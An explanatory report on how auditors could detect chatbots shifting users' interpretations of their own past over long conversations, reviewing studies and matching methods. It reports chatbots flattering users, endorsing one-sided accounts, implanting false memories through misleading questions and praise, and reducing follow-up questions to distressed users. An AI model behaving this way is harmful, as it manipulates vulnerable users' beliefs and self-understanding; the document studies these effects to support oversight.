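# Detecting changes in how people describe their past over long AI conversations

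## What an auditor is looking for

People talk to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Replika about events in their lives, like a divorce, a falling-out with a friend or a bad year at school. Some return to the same event weeks or months later. Chatbot companies often keep old conversations by default, and some systems also carry a short summary of them into new ones (cross-session memory). A chat history can therefore contain one person's descriptions of the same event at different times, and anyone with access to the history can compare them.

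An auditor compares a person's earlier and later descriptions of their past, looking for cases where the feeling or meaning has changed but the facts have not, and then tries to work out whether the chatbot contributed. There is some experimental evidence that chatbots can change how people see events in their own past, but ordinary safety testing is poorly suited to detecting this because it mostly scores single conversations. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that persuasion spread across many sessions is harder to detect than manipulation within one. They want researchers to treat the chatbot as an intervention on people and measure what happens to them over time.

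### One event, two accounts

In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot in January that she has lost her job. Her manager let her go in a ten-minute phone call after four years, with two months' pay. In July she mentions it again while asking for help with an application. She gives the same details, but the story has a different point.

| | January | July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Phone call, four years, two months' pay | The same |
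| Who caused it | An unfair manager | Herself, through lack of ambition |
| Could she have prevented it | No | By implication, yes |
| What it was | A humiliation | "A push I needed" |
| Valence | -0.6 | -0.2 |

An *account* is a person's telling, on a known date, of a past event they lived through. This user has given two accounts of the same event, which makes them *paired accounts*. *Valence* is how positive or negative an emotion or description is, rated here from -1 to +1. An *appraisal* is a person's judgment of what the event means, such as who caused it, whether it was fair and whether anyone could have controlled it. Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013), in *Levels of Valence*, point out that people appraise recalled events as well as present ones, so the user can judge the same phone call differently each time they recall it. *Appraisal coding* is rating an account on a fixed list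 of such judgments. A *frame* is an interpretation that someone can adopt without changing any fact, such as "a push I needed".

*Drift* is a change in valence or appraisal across paired accounts, whatever its cause. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since a person's account also drifts when they get over something.

An auditor needs to measure both valence and appraisals. In the example, valence rose by 0.4, which on its own would suggest that the user is getting over the job loss, but her appraisals show that she now blames herself. Shuman and colleagues describe five judgments that can each be positive or negative independently: whether the event is pleasant, whether it helps the person's goals, whether the person has power over it, whether it fits their idea of who they are, and whether it is morally good. (They don't claim that the list is complete.) They call these judgments micro-valences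 and the single overall number macro-valence. In July the job loss looks better for the user's goals and worse for her picture of herself. Macro-valence can rise while one of the micro-valences falls, and on this theory such conflicts are also one way mixed feelings arise.

### Words and feelings

The auditor can see only *expressed emotion*, the emotion visible in the user's words, which may differ from what the user feels. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) separates the emotion a person has during an event, the emotion they put into a post about it, and the emotion a reader takes from the post. The study collected 7,200 social media posts whose writers had labelled their own emotions and appraisals, and asked other people to reconstruct those labels for 1,440 of them. On appraisals, the readers were about as accurate as guessing the dataset's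 average rating every time. An auditor with a full chat history may do better, because these were posts with pictures and often lacked context that a long conversation would supply, but the auditor would still be inferring the user's experience from text.

A small trial of two chatbots shows that the tone of people's messages can improve much more than the mood they report. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) had university students practise mindfulness skills for 30 days, some with a general chatbot and some with one built around dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that teaches people to manage emotions. A language model scored the first and last message of each session from 0 (negative) to 10 (positive). The students also picked an emoji for their mood before and after each session, which the researchers converted to the same scale. The text became 4.28 points more positive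 on average with the specialised chatbot, against 1.59 with the general one (p = .02). Reported mood rose by 0.61 and 0.14, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of 14 and 13.

A likelier explanation than bad scoring is that opening and closing messages serve different purposes. A session that begins with a complaint and ends with a thank-you will show a big rise whatever the student feels. The scoring itself was probably sound, since the model's scores agreed well with those of two human raters who judged a sample of the messages without seeing its output. Ye and colleagues themselves treat the text score as a measure of language, not emotional state. For the job-loss user, an auditor can safely say that her July account is less negative than her January one, but someone would have to ask her whether she feels better.

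### Why a fact check finds nothing

A fact checker compares the claims in a text with a record. In the job-loss example, the record would be the dismissal letter, the phone log and the payslip, and both accounts agree with all of them. Neither "a push I needed" nor "I lacked ambition" contradicts any document, unless someone had measured her ambition at the time. The chatbot could also have described the job loss as a push she needed ten times between the two accounts without stating anything false.

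Chatbots can also implant false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a film of a robbery. A chatbot that asked five misleading questions and praised wrong answers produced false memories on 36% of the points it asked about, compared with 11% without such questioning. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot slipped errors into a discussion of an article. Researchers in both studies could compare people's memories with the film or article, but an auditor has no such original for a description like "a push I needed".

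*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, similarly distinguishes inaccurate beliefs about reality from value judgments that are not authentically the person's own. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might falsely convince this person that the forest is scrubland. Or the person might know that the forest matters ecologically but, under pressure they don't notice, come to think that economic needs should override that.

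People can change how they see their past even when nobody suggests an interpretation. In *Reappraising a Parent can Occur With Non-suggestive Questions*, Patihis and Herrera (2024) asked some of their 301 American participants to write down recent examples of their mother showing qualities such as warmth and competence, and asked others for examples of her lacking them. All the examples came from the participants' own lives. Afterwards, the first group rated their mothers 4.11 out of 5 on average, the second group 2.87, and people who got no prompts 3.67. Those who had written about good qualities also remembered feeling more happiness towards their mothers in childhood, by about 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Differences in current feelings remained four weeks later.

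That was one session of about 19 minutes, and a second experiment, which measured people before as well as after, found somewhat weaker effects. The study also examined feelings about a person rather than an event. Still, it suggests that an auditor who searches a chatbot's replies only for interpretations will miss some of the chatbot's influence, because the choice of question alone can have an effect.

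### Three sources of drift

Suppose the change in the job-loss user's account is real. It could have come from three places.

*Natural change* is the change in her account of the past that would have occurred by July if she had never used the chatbot. Her job situation and her friends' opinions could have affected her account over those six months, and unpleasant memories tend to become less painful with time.

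The *retelling effect* is drift caused by telling the event, regardless of who or what is listening. Putting a humiliation into words may change how a person describes it. The counterfactual is a July in which she wrote the story in a notebook instead, just as often and at the same length.

*System influence* is drift caused by what the chatbot said, left out or brought up again. It can also keep an account from changing. The counterfactual keeps her tellings and replaces the chatbot's side of the conversation with something that contributes nothing. Omissions matter because a question that would have complicated the story may never come. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, followed 110 people who talked weekly with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and found that over four weeks it asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. A chatbot with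 memory can also bring back an old account. Kvietkute (2026), in *Conversational AI and the Temporal Ecology of Self-Reflection*, imagines a person who concludes after a quarrel that they have "always been the one who gives way". Months later the friendship has partly healed and the person sees it differently, but the old sentence is still in the transcript, and a stored summary of that evening can shape a new reply without anyone asking for it.

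The arithmetic is simple, even though nobody can observe two of the quantities in it. Let $V_0$ be the valence of the July account in the world without the chatbot and $V_{\text{tell}}$ its valence in the notebook world. Then

$$V_{\text{July}} - V_{\text{Jan}} = (V_0 - V_{\text{Jan}}) + (V_{\text{tell}} - V_0) + (V_{\text{July}} - V_{\text{tell}})$$

where the brackets are natural change, the retelling effect and system influence, in that order. (In the world without the chatbot she still talks to her friends, so the middle bracket counts only the extra telling that the chatbot occasioned. The January score should come from what she wrote before the chatbot first replied.)

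With invented values of $V_0 = -0.3$ and $V_{\text{tell}} = -0.25$, her 0.4 of drift is 0.3 natural change, 0.05 retelling and 0.05 system influence, so the chatbot had little effect. If $V_0$ and $V_{\text{tell}}$ were both 0 instead, she would have recovered by 0.6 on her own, and the chatbot held her back by 0.2. An auditor would see the same two accounts from her in either case. Similarly, a user whose account doesn't change at all might have healed if the chatbot had stopped bringing the event up.

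Each appraisal has its own sum, and the results can differ. Time may well have lessened the humiliation while the chatbot introduced the self-blame.

### The questions, in order

An audit comes down to six questions.

1. Are these accounts of the same event? If the July message is about a different job, there is nothing to compare.
2. Did the account change, in valence, in appraisal or in both?
3. Is the change larger than noise? The user would not score exactly -0.6 twice if she told the story on a Monday and again on the Tuesday.
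4. Would it have happened anyway, through natural change or through telling the story to anyone?
5. Did the system cause it? Here the auditor needs to connect the drift to something the chatbot said, left out or brought up again.
6. Is it a harm?

The order matters because a "no" early on makes the later questions pointless, and because the evidence gets harder to find with each question. An auditor who has only one person's chat history may get no further than question 3. Reporting that the account changed by more than noise, for unknown reasons, is a respectable finding as long as nobody presents it as an answer to question 5. Harm comes last because showing that a chatbot caused a change doesn't settle whether the change was harmful, since the user may be glad of it.

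### Who runs the audit

The provider has by far the best data: both sides of the conversation, the stored memories, and a record of which model wrote each reply. Its engineers have little use for one user's July account. They mostly want a rate across many users, and to know which change to the model or the memory feature moved that rate. A provider also has a commercial reason to count rising valence as success, and its usual signal of user satisfaction won't correct for this. Sharma and colleagues, whose team included Anthropic staff, found that conversations they had flagged as potentially distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. They analysed 1.5 million conversations, but privacy restrictions confined them to single transcripts, so they could not have followed anyone from January to July.

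An outside body, such as a regulator or an independent auditing firm, wants a finding that people who don't trust the provider can accept. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for such bodies in general because companies in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". They propose that auditors cover "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI and facilitation of self-harm. Drift seems to belong in this category, though they don't list it. An outside body will also want to compare companies, which favours a fixed coding scheme and thresholds set in advance, even where a provider's in-house measure would be more sensitive. Chu and colleagues show how hard it is to make such comparisons from outside. Users donated their Replika and Character.AI transcripts, while their GPT-4.1 transcripts came from a controlled study, so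 they treat differences between the platforms as partly differences between the datasets.

Researchers can get records without the provider's cooperation through *data donation*, in which users export their own chat histories and hand them over. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people did this, using their right of access under European data protection law.

The user wants to know about one case. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 19 people, and some of its logs came directly from users who said that using a chatbot had done them some psychological harm. The job-loss user might have a milder worry about whether "a push I needed" is her own conclusion. *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to take that worry seriously. In that study, 28 people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful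 experience and then read a version that an AI had rewritten in a more constructive light. Negative feeling fell by 0.61 points on a five-point scale. The sense that the text was their own fell by 1.93, and the sense that it was true to who they currently were fell by 1.29. One participant complained that the rewrite had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". The participants knew that an AI had rewritten their text and could compare the two versions side by side. Someone who picks up a frame over six months of conversation has no such comparison unless an auditor makes one for her.

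A user auditing her own conversations can't learn from a provider's average, however accurate, whether the chatbot changed how she describes her past. If it raises valence by 0.05 on average across a million users, it may still have had no effect on her, or a large one. She also can't observe how she would have written over those six months without it. But she can say what she felt in July, which no other auditor can read off the transcript, and whether she still stands by what she wrote.

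## What experiments show about chatbots and past events

A single conversation with a chatbot can change how people judge something they did in the past. The best evidence is an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. Afterwards, the two groups' ratings of how right they had been differed by about one point on a seven-point scale.

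Researchers know much less about months of chatbot use, which is what an auditor would usually examine. None of the experiments below collected two accounts of the same event from the same person on different dates. They still help an auditor decide which judgments to score and how small a change the audit must be able to detect.

### An approving and a disapproving chatbot

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. For the experiment with 800 people, they sought participants who had experienced one of four kinds of conflict: a dispute over boundaries in a relationship, getting involved in someone else's business, excluding someone, or making someone uncomfortable. They turned away about half of their recruits, who could recall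 nothing "very similar". In a preprint of the study under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately chose ambiguous situations, to leave room for beliefs to change, and kept the stakes fairly low to avoid distressing anyone.

Each participant described the conflict to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and discussed it for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right or wrong their behaviour had been. They also rated how willing they were to apologise, to do something to make things better, and to change something about themselves.

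People who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26) and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75). These are big differences for one short conversation, but the groups still overlapped a lot. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a random person from the approving chatbot group would rate themselves more in the right than a random person from the other group only about two times in three.

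The one-point gap is between a sycophantic chatbot and a disapproving one, so it doesn't show how either compares with no conversation. The reported figures imply group averages of roughly 5.2 for the approving chatbot and 4.2 for the disapproving one. Because nobody rated themselves before the conversation, the approving chatbot could have raised ratings from 4.2, the disapproving one could have lowered them from 5.2, or both could have contributed. Patihis and Herrera did include a group without prompts, and found that negative prompts moved people nearly twice as far as positive ones. Something similar could have happened here.

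Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot, and say that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This is a problem for an auditor too, because a chatbot that is given a one-sided story and only helps with the next step may, in effect, be endorsing it. The team also found that the approving chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. This analysis was exploratory and doesn't establish that the omission caused the shift, but an auditor could look for the same omission in a transcript.

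The approving chatbot was realistic, at least by the standards of the models available in 2025. The researchers checked that it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did. They also gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The disapproving chatbot does not resemble any ordinary product.

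Two further experiments used other people's conflicts, adapted from posts on the same forum. Participants imagined themselves in the poster's place and read a single reply. The gaps in rightness were larger, at 2.07 and 1.55 points, plausibly because people are easier to sway about a quarrel they never had. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the story, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. This is somewhat encouraging for an auditor, because the difference appeared in people's own writing as well as in their questionnaire answers.

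### A neutral chatbot, and a warning

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot. A model wrote a reply without instructions about whose side to take, and a second pass removed any remaining validating language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did.

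This may mean that the disapproving chatbot caused much of the effect in the earlier study. But the two studies also measured different things. Someone can become surer that they were right to leave a party early without deciding that the host behaved badly. An auditor should therefore score users' views of their own conduct separately from their views of other people's conduct, and shouldn't assume that flattery leads users to blame others.

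Warning people about sycophancy doesn't seem to protect them much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the conflict conversation with 2,610 people, all of whom used the approving chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made them trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. Their ratings of how right they had been fell by only 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, depending on the wording. A difference that small could easily be chance, though the data can't rule out a reduction of up to about 0.2. So if the job-loss user from the previous section says she never took the chatbot seriously, an auditor shouldn't take that as evidence that it didn't affect her.

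### Several weeks of conversations

In *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models*, Fan and Liu (2025) followed 16 adults in China who reported mild to moderate distress. Each had two sessions a week for four weeks with Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, for 128 sessions in all. The researchers configured the chatbot to be supportive and encourage reflection. Participants chose their own topics.

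Over the four weeks, the overlap between the participants' words and the chatbot's rose from 14.8% to 31.6%. References to things the chatbot had said earlier rose from an average of 1.2 to 3.3. Positive emotion words such as "hopeful" rose from 2.3% to 3.5% of what participants wrote (p = .02), and scores on a questionnaire about finding meaning in difficult experiences rose from 23.8 to 28.4. In the last week, a quarter of the participants (about four people) wrote in their diaries that the chatbot had given them a "fresh way" to frame a problem. One example, of the kind an auditor would look for, was treating a conflict at work as a chance to practise assertiveness.

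The study had no control group, so it can't show that the chatbot caused any of these changes. People who join a study while distressed often feel better a month later whatever they do. The changing topics are an even bigger problem for detecting drift, because a participant who talked about a breakup in week 1 and a new job in week 4 would use more positive words without seeing the breakup any differently.

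The word overlap is also hard to interpret. Fan and Liu don't say which of the chatbot's messages they compared each user's words with. If they included all earlier sessions, overlap would tend to rise because the chatbot had used more words by then. The chatbot might also have been picking up the participants' vocabulary. People who found the chatbot more empathic tended to share more of its language (r = .44, reported as p = .04), but with 16 people, a correlation of that size gives a p-value of about .09 on a two-sided test.

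One participant's diary points towards the retelling effect. They wrote that "just typing about my worries" every week had forced them to organise their thoughts, which writing in a notebook might also have done.

The study shows that an auditor could track these measures through real conversations, and it gives a rough idea of how much they change. People used about one extra positive word in every 80. A change that small can show up across a month of messages, but nobody could detect it by comparing two short accounts.

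The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues was much larger and had proper comparison groups. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. People found the sycophantic chatbot more understanding and felt better after talking to it. By the end, however, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). General emotional well-being did not differ between the chatbot groups.

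An auditor who scored only people's mood at the end of each conversation would have concluded that the sycophantic chatbot was helping them. The researchers didn't ask about particular past events, and they wiped the chat history after every session, so the trial provides little evidence about chatbots that remember old accounts. The group without a chatbot only filled in surveys at the beginning and end, so comparing it with the other groups would mix the effect of the chatbot with the effect of talking about one's problems at all.

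### The same facts, a different judgment

Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, tested both memory for facts and moral judgment. They showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of a shop robbery. Fifteen minutes later, the participants wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4. Thirteen used the ordinary chatbot, and 15 used a version with instructions from an eyewitness interviewing protocol. This version asked open questions ("What color was the vehicle?") and avoided leading ones ("Was the vehicle red?"). An hour later, everyone answered 50 factual questions and 14 questions about their views of the incident.

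The groups remembered the facts equally well, with averages of 24.23 and 24.20 correct answers. But people who had used the ordinary chatbot took a harsher view of the intruder. They averaged 8.15 on a measure where higher scores are more favourable to him, compared with 10.00 for the guided group (p = .043). The researchers found no significant difference in how violent the incident seemed, how strongly people reacted emotionally or how clearly they thought they understood it.

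The groups differed in judgment but not in the facts or the feeling, which is the pattern an audit of drift is meant to find. However, the evidence is weak. With four measures and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be roughly one in five. The factual test may also have been too hard to reveal a difference, because participants got fewer than half the answers right when choosing between yes, no and unsure. As with the conflict study, the results don't show which group changed. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the ordinary chatbot amplified people's existing biases, but the careful questioning could equally have softened them. Their pilot study included a condition without GPT, in which people's recall kept changing anyway, but they left that condition out of the main experiment.

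According to the interviews, participants caught obvious inventions, such as sounds added to a silent video. They were much less sure about plausible details that fitted the story, and tended to blame their own memory. One participant said that if you start in the wrong direction, the chatbot "will let you go further down the road".

The participants had watched strangers on a screen. Someone describing their own divorce knows far more about it and has stronger feelings about it, which might make their judgment harder or easier to shift.

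### Reading a rewritten version of one's own story

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct study of a chatbot supplying a new frame for a person's own story. They had GPT-4o pick out unhelpful patterns of thought in each participant's story, challenge them, write a more balanced version and connect it to the person's values. Participants read only the finished text, which was in the first person, as though they had written it themselves.

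Participants felt less negative and rated their emotion 1.39 points less intense on a ten-point scale. Positive feeling rose by only 0.05. The new version felt less true to who they were, but 0.61 points closer, on a five-point scale, to who they wanted to be. A single valence score could show an improvement but would hide most of this, including that people felt less bad but hardly happier and that the new version felt less true to them.

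This study had no control group either, and its timing probably exaggerated the effect of the rewrite. Participants gave their "before" ratings just after writing about something stressful, when they were likely to feel worse than usual. Some of the drop might have happened if they had just reread their own text or waited ten minutes.

Some participants took up new interpretations. One said that the word "beneficial" in the rewrite had made her think about a past relationship in a way she hadn't before. Others resisted parts of the text when the researchers let them edit it. One objected to a line in which they committed to embracing their identity, because they could not say that with confidence, and another corrected a passage where the AI had misunderstood what happened.

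An ordinary chat rarely leaves such a clear record of disagreement, because a user who dislikes a frame may just ignore it and ask about something else. An auditor therefore can't assume that a user who didn't object has adopted the frame, and needs to check whether it appears later in the user's own words. Yang and colleagues didn't ask anyone to retell the story, so their study doesn't show how often frames reappear this way.

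### What size of change to look for

No study seems to have repeatedly scored the same person's accounts of the same event over months of chatbot use. A search of preprints found none, though a psychology or medical journal may have published one. Any target for an audit therefore has to come from shorter experiments on related questions. The table below converts each rating scale to run from -1 to +1, like the valence scale used here, so a one-point gap on a seven-point scale becomes 0.33.

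| What people rated | What the researchers compared | Difference on a scale from -1 to +1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How right they were in a conflict (Cheng and colleagues) | Approving and disapproving chatbots, one conversation | 0.34 |
| Negative feeling (Yang and colleagues) | Before and after reading a rewrite | 0.31 |
| View of a robber (Zhou and colleagues) | Ordinary and guided chatbots, one statement | 0.21 |
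| Willingness to repair a relationship (Cheng and colleagues) | Approving and disapproving chatbots, one conversation | 0.16 |
| Satisfaction with social life (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Sycophantic and neutral chatbots, three weeks | 0.06 |

These measures differ, so the last column gives only orders of magnitude. The 0.34 is probably too high a target for an audit because it is the difference between two chatbots pushing in opposite directions. The 0.06 comes from the largest trial and a fairer comparison, but it concerns people's social lives in general. It seems sensible to plan for changes of about 0.05 to 0.2. An audit that could only detect changes of 0.3 would miss most changes in that range.

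Detecting differences this small requires many users. By a common rule of thumb, a comparison between two groups needs about $16/d^2$ people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations. The conflict study's one-point gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, which requires around 45 people per group. The drop in social satisfaction was 0.2 standard deviations, which requires 400 per group. A chatbot provider could easily study that many users, but a researcher with 300 donated chat histories would probably detect an effect the size of the larger one and miss one the size of the smaller.

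There is little direct evidence that appraisals can change when the overall tone does not. The small robbery study suggests that they can, and in the three-week trial mood and judgment moved in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure mood. Scoring appraisals as well as tone is still worthwhile, because missing the change entirely would be much worse than doing the extra scoring. The evidence is strongest for changes in how users view their own conduct. Blame of other people is also worth scoring, although the only test so far against a neutral chatbot found no effect.

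In the conflict study, the groups differed after eight rounds of conversation, although nobody checked whether the difference lasted even a week. If something similar happened to the job-loss user, her view of the dismissal could have changed before the January conversation ended. An auditor who treated that whole conversation as her first account would mix her original view with one the chatbot had already influenced, and might find no change by July. It would be better to score her opening message and her last description of the dismissal that day separately, then check which one her July account resembles.

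## Finding repeated accounts of the same event

To compare the job-loss user's January and July accounts, an auditor first has to find them among what may be hundreds of conversations about recipes, spreadsheets and other people. Software can do most of the searching, but nobody seems to have measured how well it matches personal stories in chat histories. The closest published tests use news reports and plot summaries, so an auditor needs to check a sample of the matches by hand. Even perfect matching would find only the events people describe twice, which aren't typical of everything that has happened to them.

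### From a chat history to a pair of accounts

The procedure has five steps. It assumes that the auditor has permission to link one user's sessions, which a later section covers.

1. Extract every passage in which the user describes something that happened to her. Only her own words count, so leave out a cover letter that the chatbot drafted and she pasted back.
2. Record who was involved, what happened, where and when. Leave blank anything she didn't say, and use the date of the message to work out phrases like "last month".
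3. Propose matches between sessions with a loose search that would rather include a wrong pair than miss a right one.
4. Confirm each proposed match with a stricter test. Reject it if any recorded detail conflicts, and send it to a human reader if the two accounts have too few details in common to settle the matter.
5. Cut out the passage about the event, so that nobody scores the rest of the message.

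The record in step 2 contains no feelings or judgments. Köber and Habermas (2017) point out in *How stable is the personal past?* that people can't plausibly alter the dates, places, people and actions in a life event, but can change how they interpret it. If the auditor also required a similar tone, the test would exclude the pairs that had drifted most.

In this invented example, the user also mentions a second, much earlier dismissal in September:

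| | January | July | September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Her manager | "My old boss" | A café owner |
| What | Let her go by phone | Let her go by phone | Let her go by phone |
| Where | The job she had held for four years | The same job | A summer job |
| When | This January | "At the start of the year" | When she was nineteen |

A loose search should propose all three pairs, and the stricter test should keep only January and July.

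Step 5 matters because the July message is mostly a request for help with an application. If she writes that the new role sounds exciting, a score for the whole message would include that excitement. "A push I needed" belongs to the account, even if it comes three sentences after she mentions the phone call. Whoever cuts out the account shouldn't know which account came first, and should note whether the user or the chatbot brought the event up.

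The loose search keeps the number of false matches manageable. Suppose a history contains 200 passages about past events, and 100 of the possible pairs are true matches. There are $200 \times 199 / 2 = 19{,}900$ possible pairs, so a test that wrongly accepted only 1% of the non-matching ones would let in 198 false pairs, about twice the number of true ones. If the search first narrowed the field to 95 true pairs and 1,000 false ones, the same test would let in ten false pairs, or roughly one in ten of the final set. (Those 1,000 would be the most confusing ones, so the real error rate would probably be higher.)

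### How accurate the matching methods are

*Cross-document event coreference* is the task of deciding whether passages in different documents refer to the same event. Programs for this task learn mostly from news. *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets* (Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues, 2026) brings together 12 public datasets for matching events, people and things. Nearly all consist of news or encyclopedia text. One contains emails, but its labels cover people and things rather than events. The standard benchmark, ECB+, has some of the least varied wording of the 12.

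The method in *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 88.4 out of 100 on ECB+ and 85.2 on a collection of reports about gun violence. These scores measure how closely a program's groupings match human ones, not the percentage of pairs it got right. The 88.4 depended on an "oracle" filter for choosing which pairs to compare, which an auditor wouldn't have. With an ordinary filter, the same method scored 82.7, and a version built on a different base system scored 86.2. The researchers also gave the program mentions that people had already marked as events, so the scores leave out any mistakes in step 1.

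The simplest alternative is to show a language model two passages and ask whether they describe the same event. Yao and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 79.2 on ECB+ but only 55.8 on the gun violence reports, where it mainly erred by merging different shootings. On one measure, its recall was 83% but its precision was 35%, so it grouped most reports of the same event together but added many that didn't belong. Current models should do much better because they are far more capable and an auditor can give them full event records instead of the single sentences GPT-3.5 received. Testing them on similar events would still be sensible, since a user's arguments with her mother may resemble each other as much as those shootings did.

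A program that scores well on news may do worse on chat. In *Generalizing Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution Across Multiple Corpora* (2020), a program trained on ECB+ scored 74.8 on that dataset, 45.1 on gun violence reports and 37.5 on football reports.

Yao and colleagues argue that these programs rely too heavily on the trigger, the word that names the event. This is a problem for an audit of drift. The job-loss user might write "fired" in January and "moved on" in July, and a program looking for similar triggers could miss that both describe the same event because she had changed how she framed it.

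Narrative similarity models compare whole stories. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which programs chose which of two plot summaries was more like a third. The best system, which used a language model, was right 78% of the time, about as often as the organisers estimate a single human annotator would be. The best system using embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together) got 72%, and guessing would get 50%. The models would score higher on ordinary cases, because the organisers kept only stories on which two language models had disagreed.

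The bigger problem is that similar stories can describe different events. The annotators' instructions told them to look past names, objects and settings. In one example, a woman loses her purse and a stranger returns it. The right match is a story about a man whose engagement ring turns up when a stranger goes magnet fishing, because the plots are alike. Annotators also said that theme had contributed to 98.6% of their decisions, and a story's theme can easily change when its teller reframes it. These models are therefore useful for proposing matches, alongside a plain search for names and dates, but not for confirming that two accounts describe the same event.

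### Accounts that are hard to match

Sometimes two accounts only partly overlap. In January the user might describe a phone call, and in July "that whole awful winter" when it happened. *Cross-document Event Identity via Dense Annotation* (2021) cites earlier work that treats identity as a continuum, with near-identity in the middle. An auditor can label such pairs "overlapping" and analyse them separately, rather than having to decide whether they describe the same event.

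Similar, repeated events can blend in memory. Bontkes, Palombo and Rubínová (2025), in *Similarity is associated with where repeated-event memories fall on the semantic–episodic continuum*, asked two groups of 97 and 419 students about regular activities such as going to the gym. The students rated how much they were mixing several occasions together at 6.5 in the first group and 6.8 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 10. They relied more on general knowledge when the occasions were more alike (r = .23 in both groups). Most of these activities were pleasant or neutral and happened several times a week, so memories of a few bad family Christmases may blend less. But if a user says "Dad always ruins Christmas", matching cannot show which Christmas she means, and she may not have a particular one in mind. The auditor should record this as an account of a pattern and pair it only with other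 accounts of the same pattern.

People also tell the same event at very different lengths. She might write 300 words about the dismissal in January and only "since I got laid off" in July. The July clause is good evidence that she means the same event, but it contains almost no appraisals. An auditor who coded the omission of the manager as a neutral view of him would find drift that isn't there. It is better to code the appraisal as missing and compare the accounts only on what both cover.

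Later accounts often include consequences the person couldn't have known about at first. By July the user may have found a better job, which is a sensible reason to call the dismissal a push she needed. The accounts should still match despite the new consequence, but a narrative similarity model might give them a lower score, since Hatzel and colleagues included outcomes among the things they asked annotators to consider. The auditor can score the description of the dismissal separately from the description of what followed. This won't fully solve the problem, because knowing how things turned out also affects how she describes the call itself. The auditor should therefore flag pairs with new consequences and report results with and without them.

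### What false pairs do to the result

Suppose 90% of an audit's pairs are true, with a mean drift of +0.10, and the other 10% wrongly join two different events, with a mean difference of +0.30. The audit will report

$$0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.12$$

which is a fifth too high. More generally, if a share $f$ of the pairs is false, the error is $f \times (d_{\text{false}} - d_{\text{true}})$, where the two $d$s are the mean differences in false and true pairs. Here the error is 0.02, which is uncomfortable when the changes worth looking for may be as small as 0.05.

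False pairs could easily bias the result in one direction. If users tend to start with the worst thing that has happened to them, a false pair will usually match that event with a later, milder one, and the user will seem to have recovered. If the differences within false pairs averaged zero instead, the audit would report 0.09. Either way, false pairs would probably add scatter and make real drift harder to detect.

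To correct for false pairs, the auditor can have people check a random sample of the confirmed pairs. If they find 20 false pairs among 200, the share of false pairs is probably between 6% and 14%. With good estimates of that share and of the average difference in false pairs, the auditor can correct the result to $(0.12 - 0.1 \times 0.30)/0.9 = 0.10$.

When the audit compares two versions of a chatbot, each version needs its own check for false pairs. A chatbot with memory may mention "your dismissal in January", which makes later accounts easier to match. If only 2% of its pairs were false, the audit would report 0.104 for that version and 0.12 for the other, although true drift was 0.10 in both. These averages don't help in an audit of a single user, but the auditor can show her the two passages and ask whether they describe the same event.

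### Which events people mention twice

The job-loss user brought up her dismissal again in July without being asked. Spontaneous pairs of accounts like hers come from events that still bother people, that have become relevant again, or that the chatbot raised. This selection can badly distort an average taken over such pairs.

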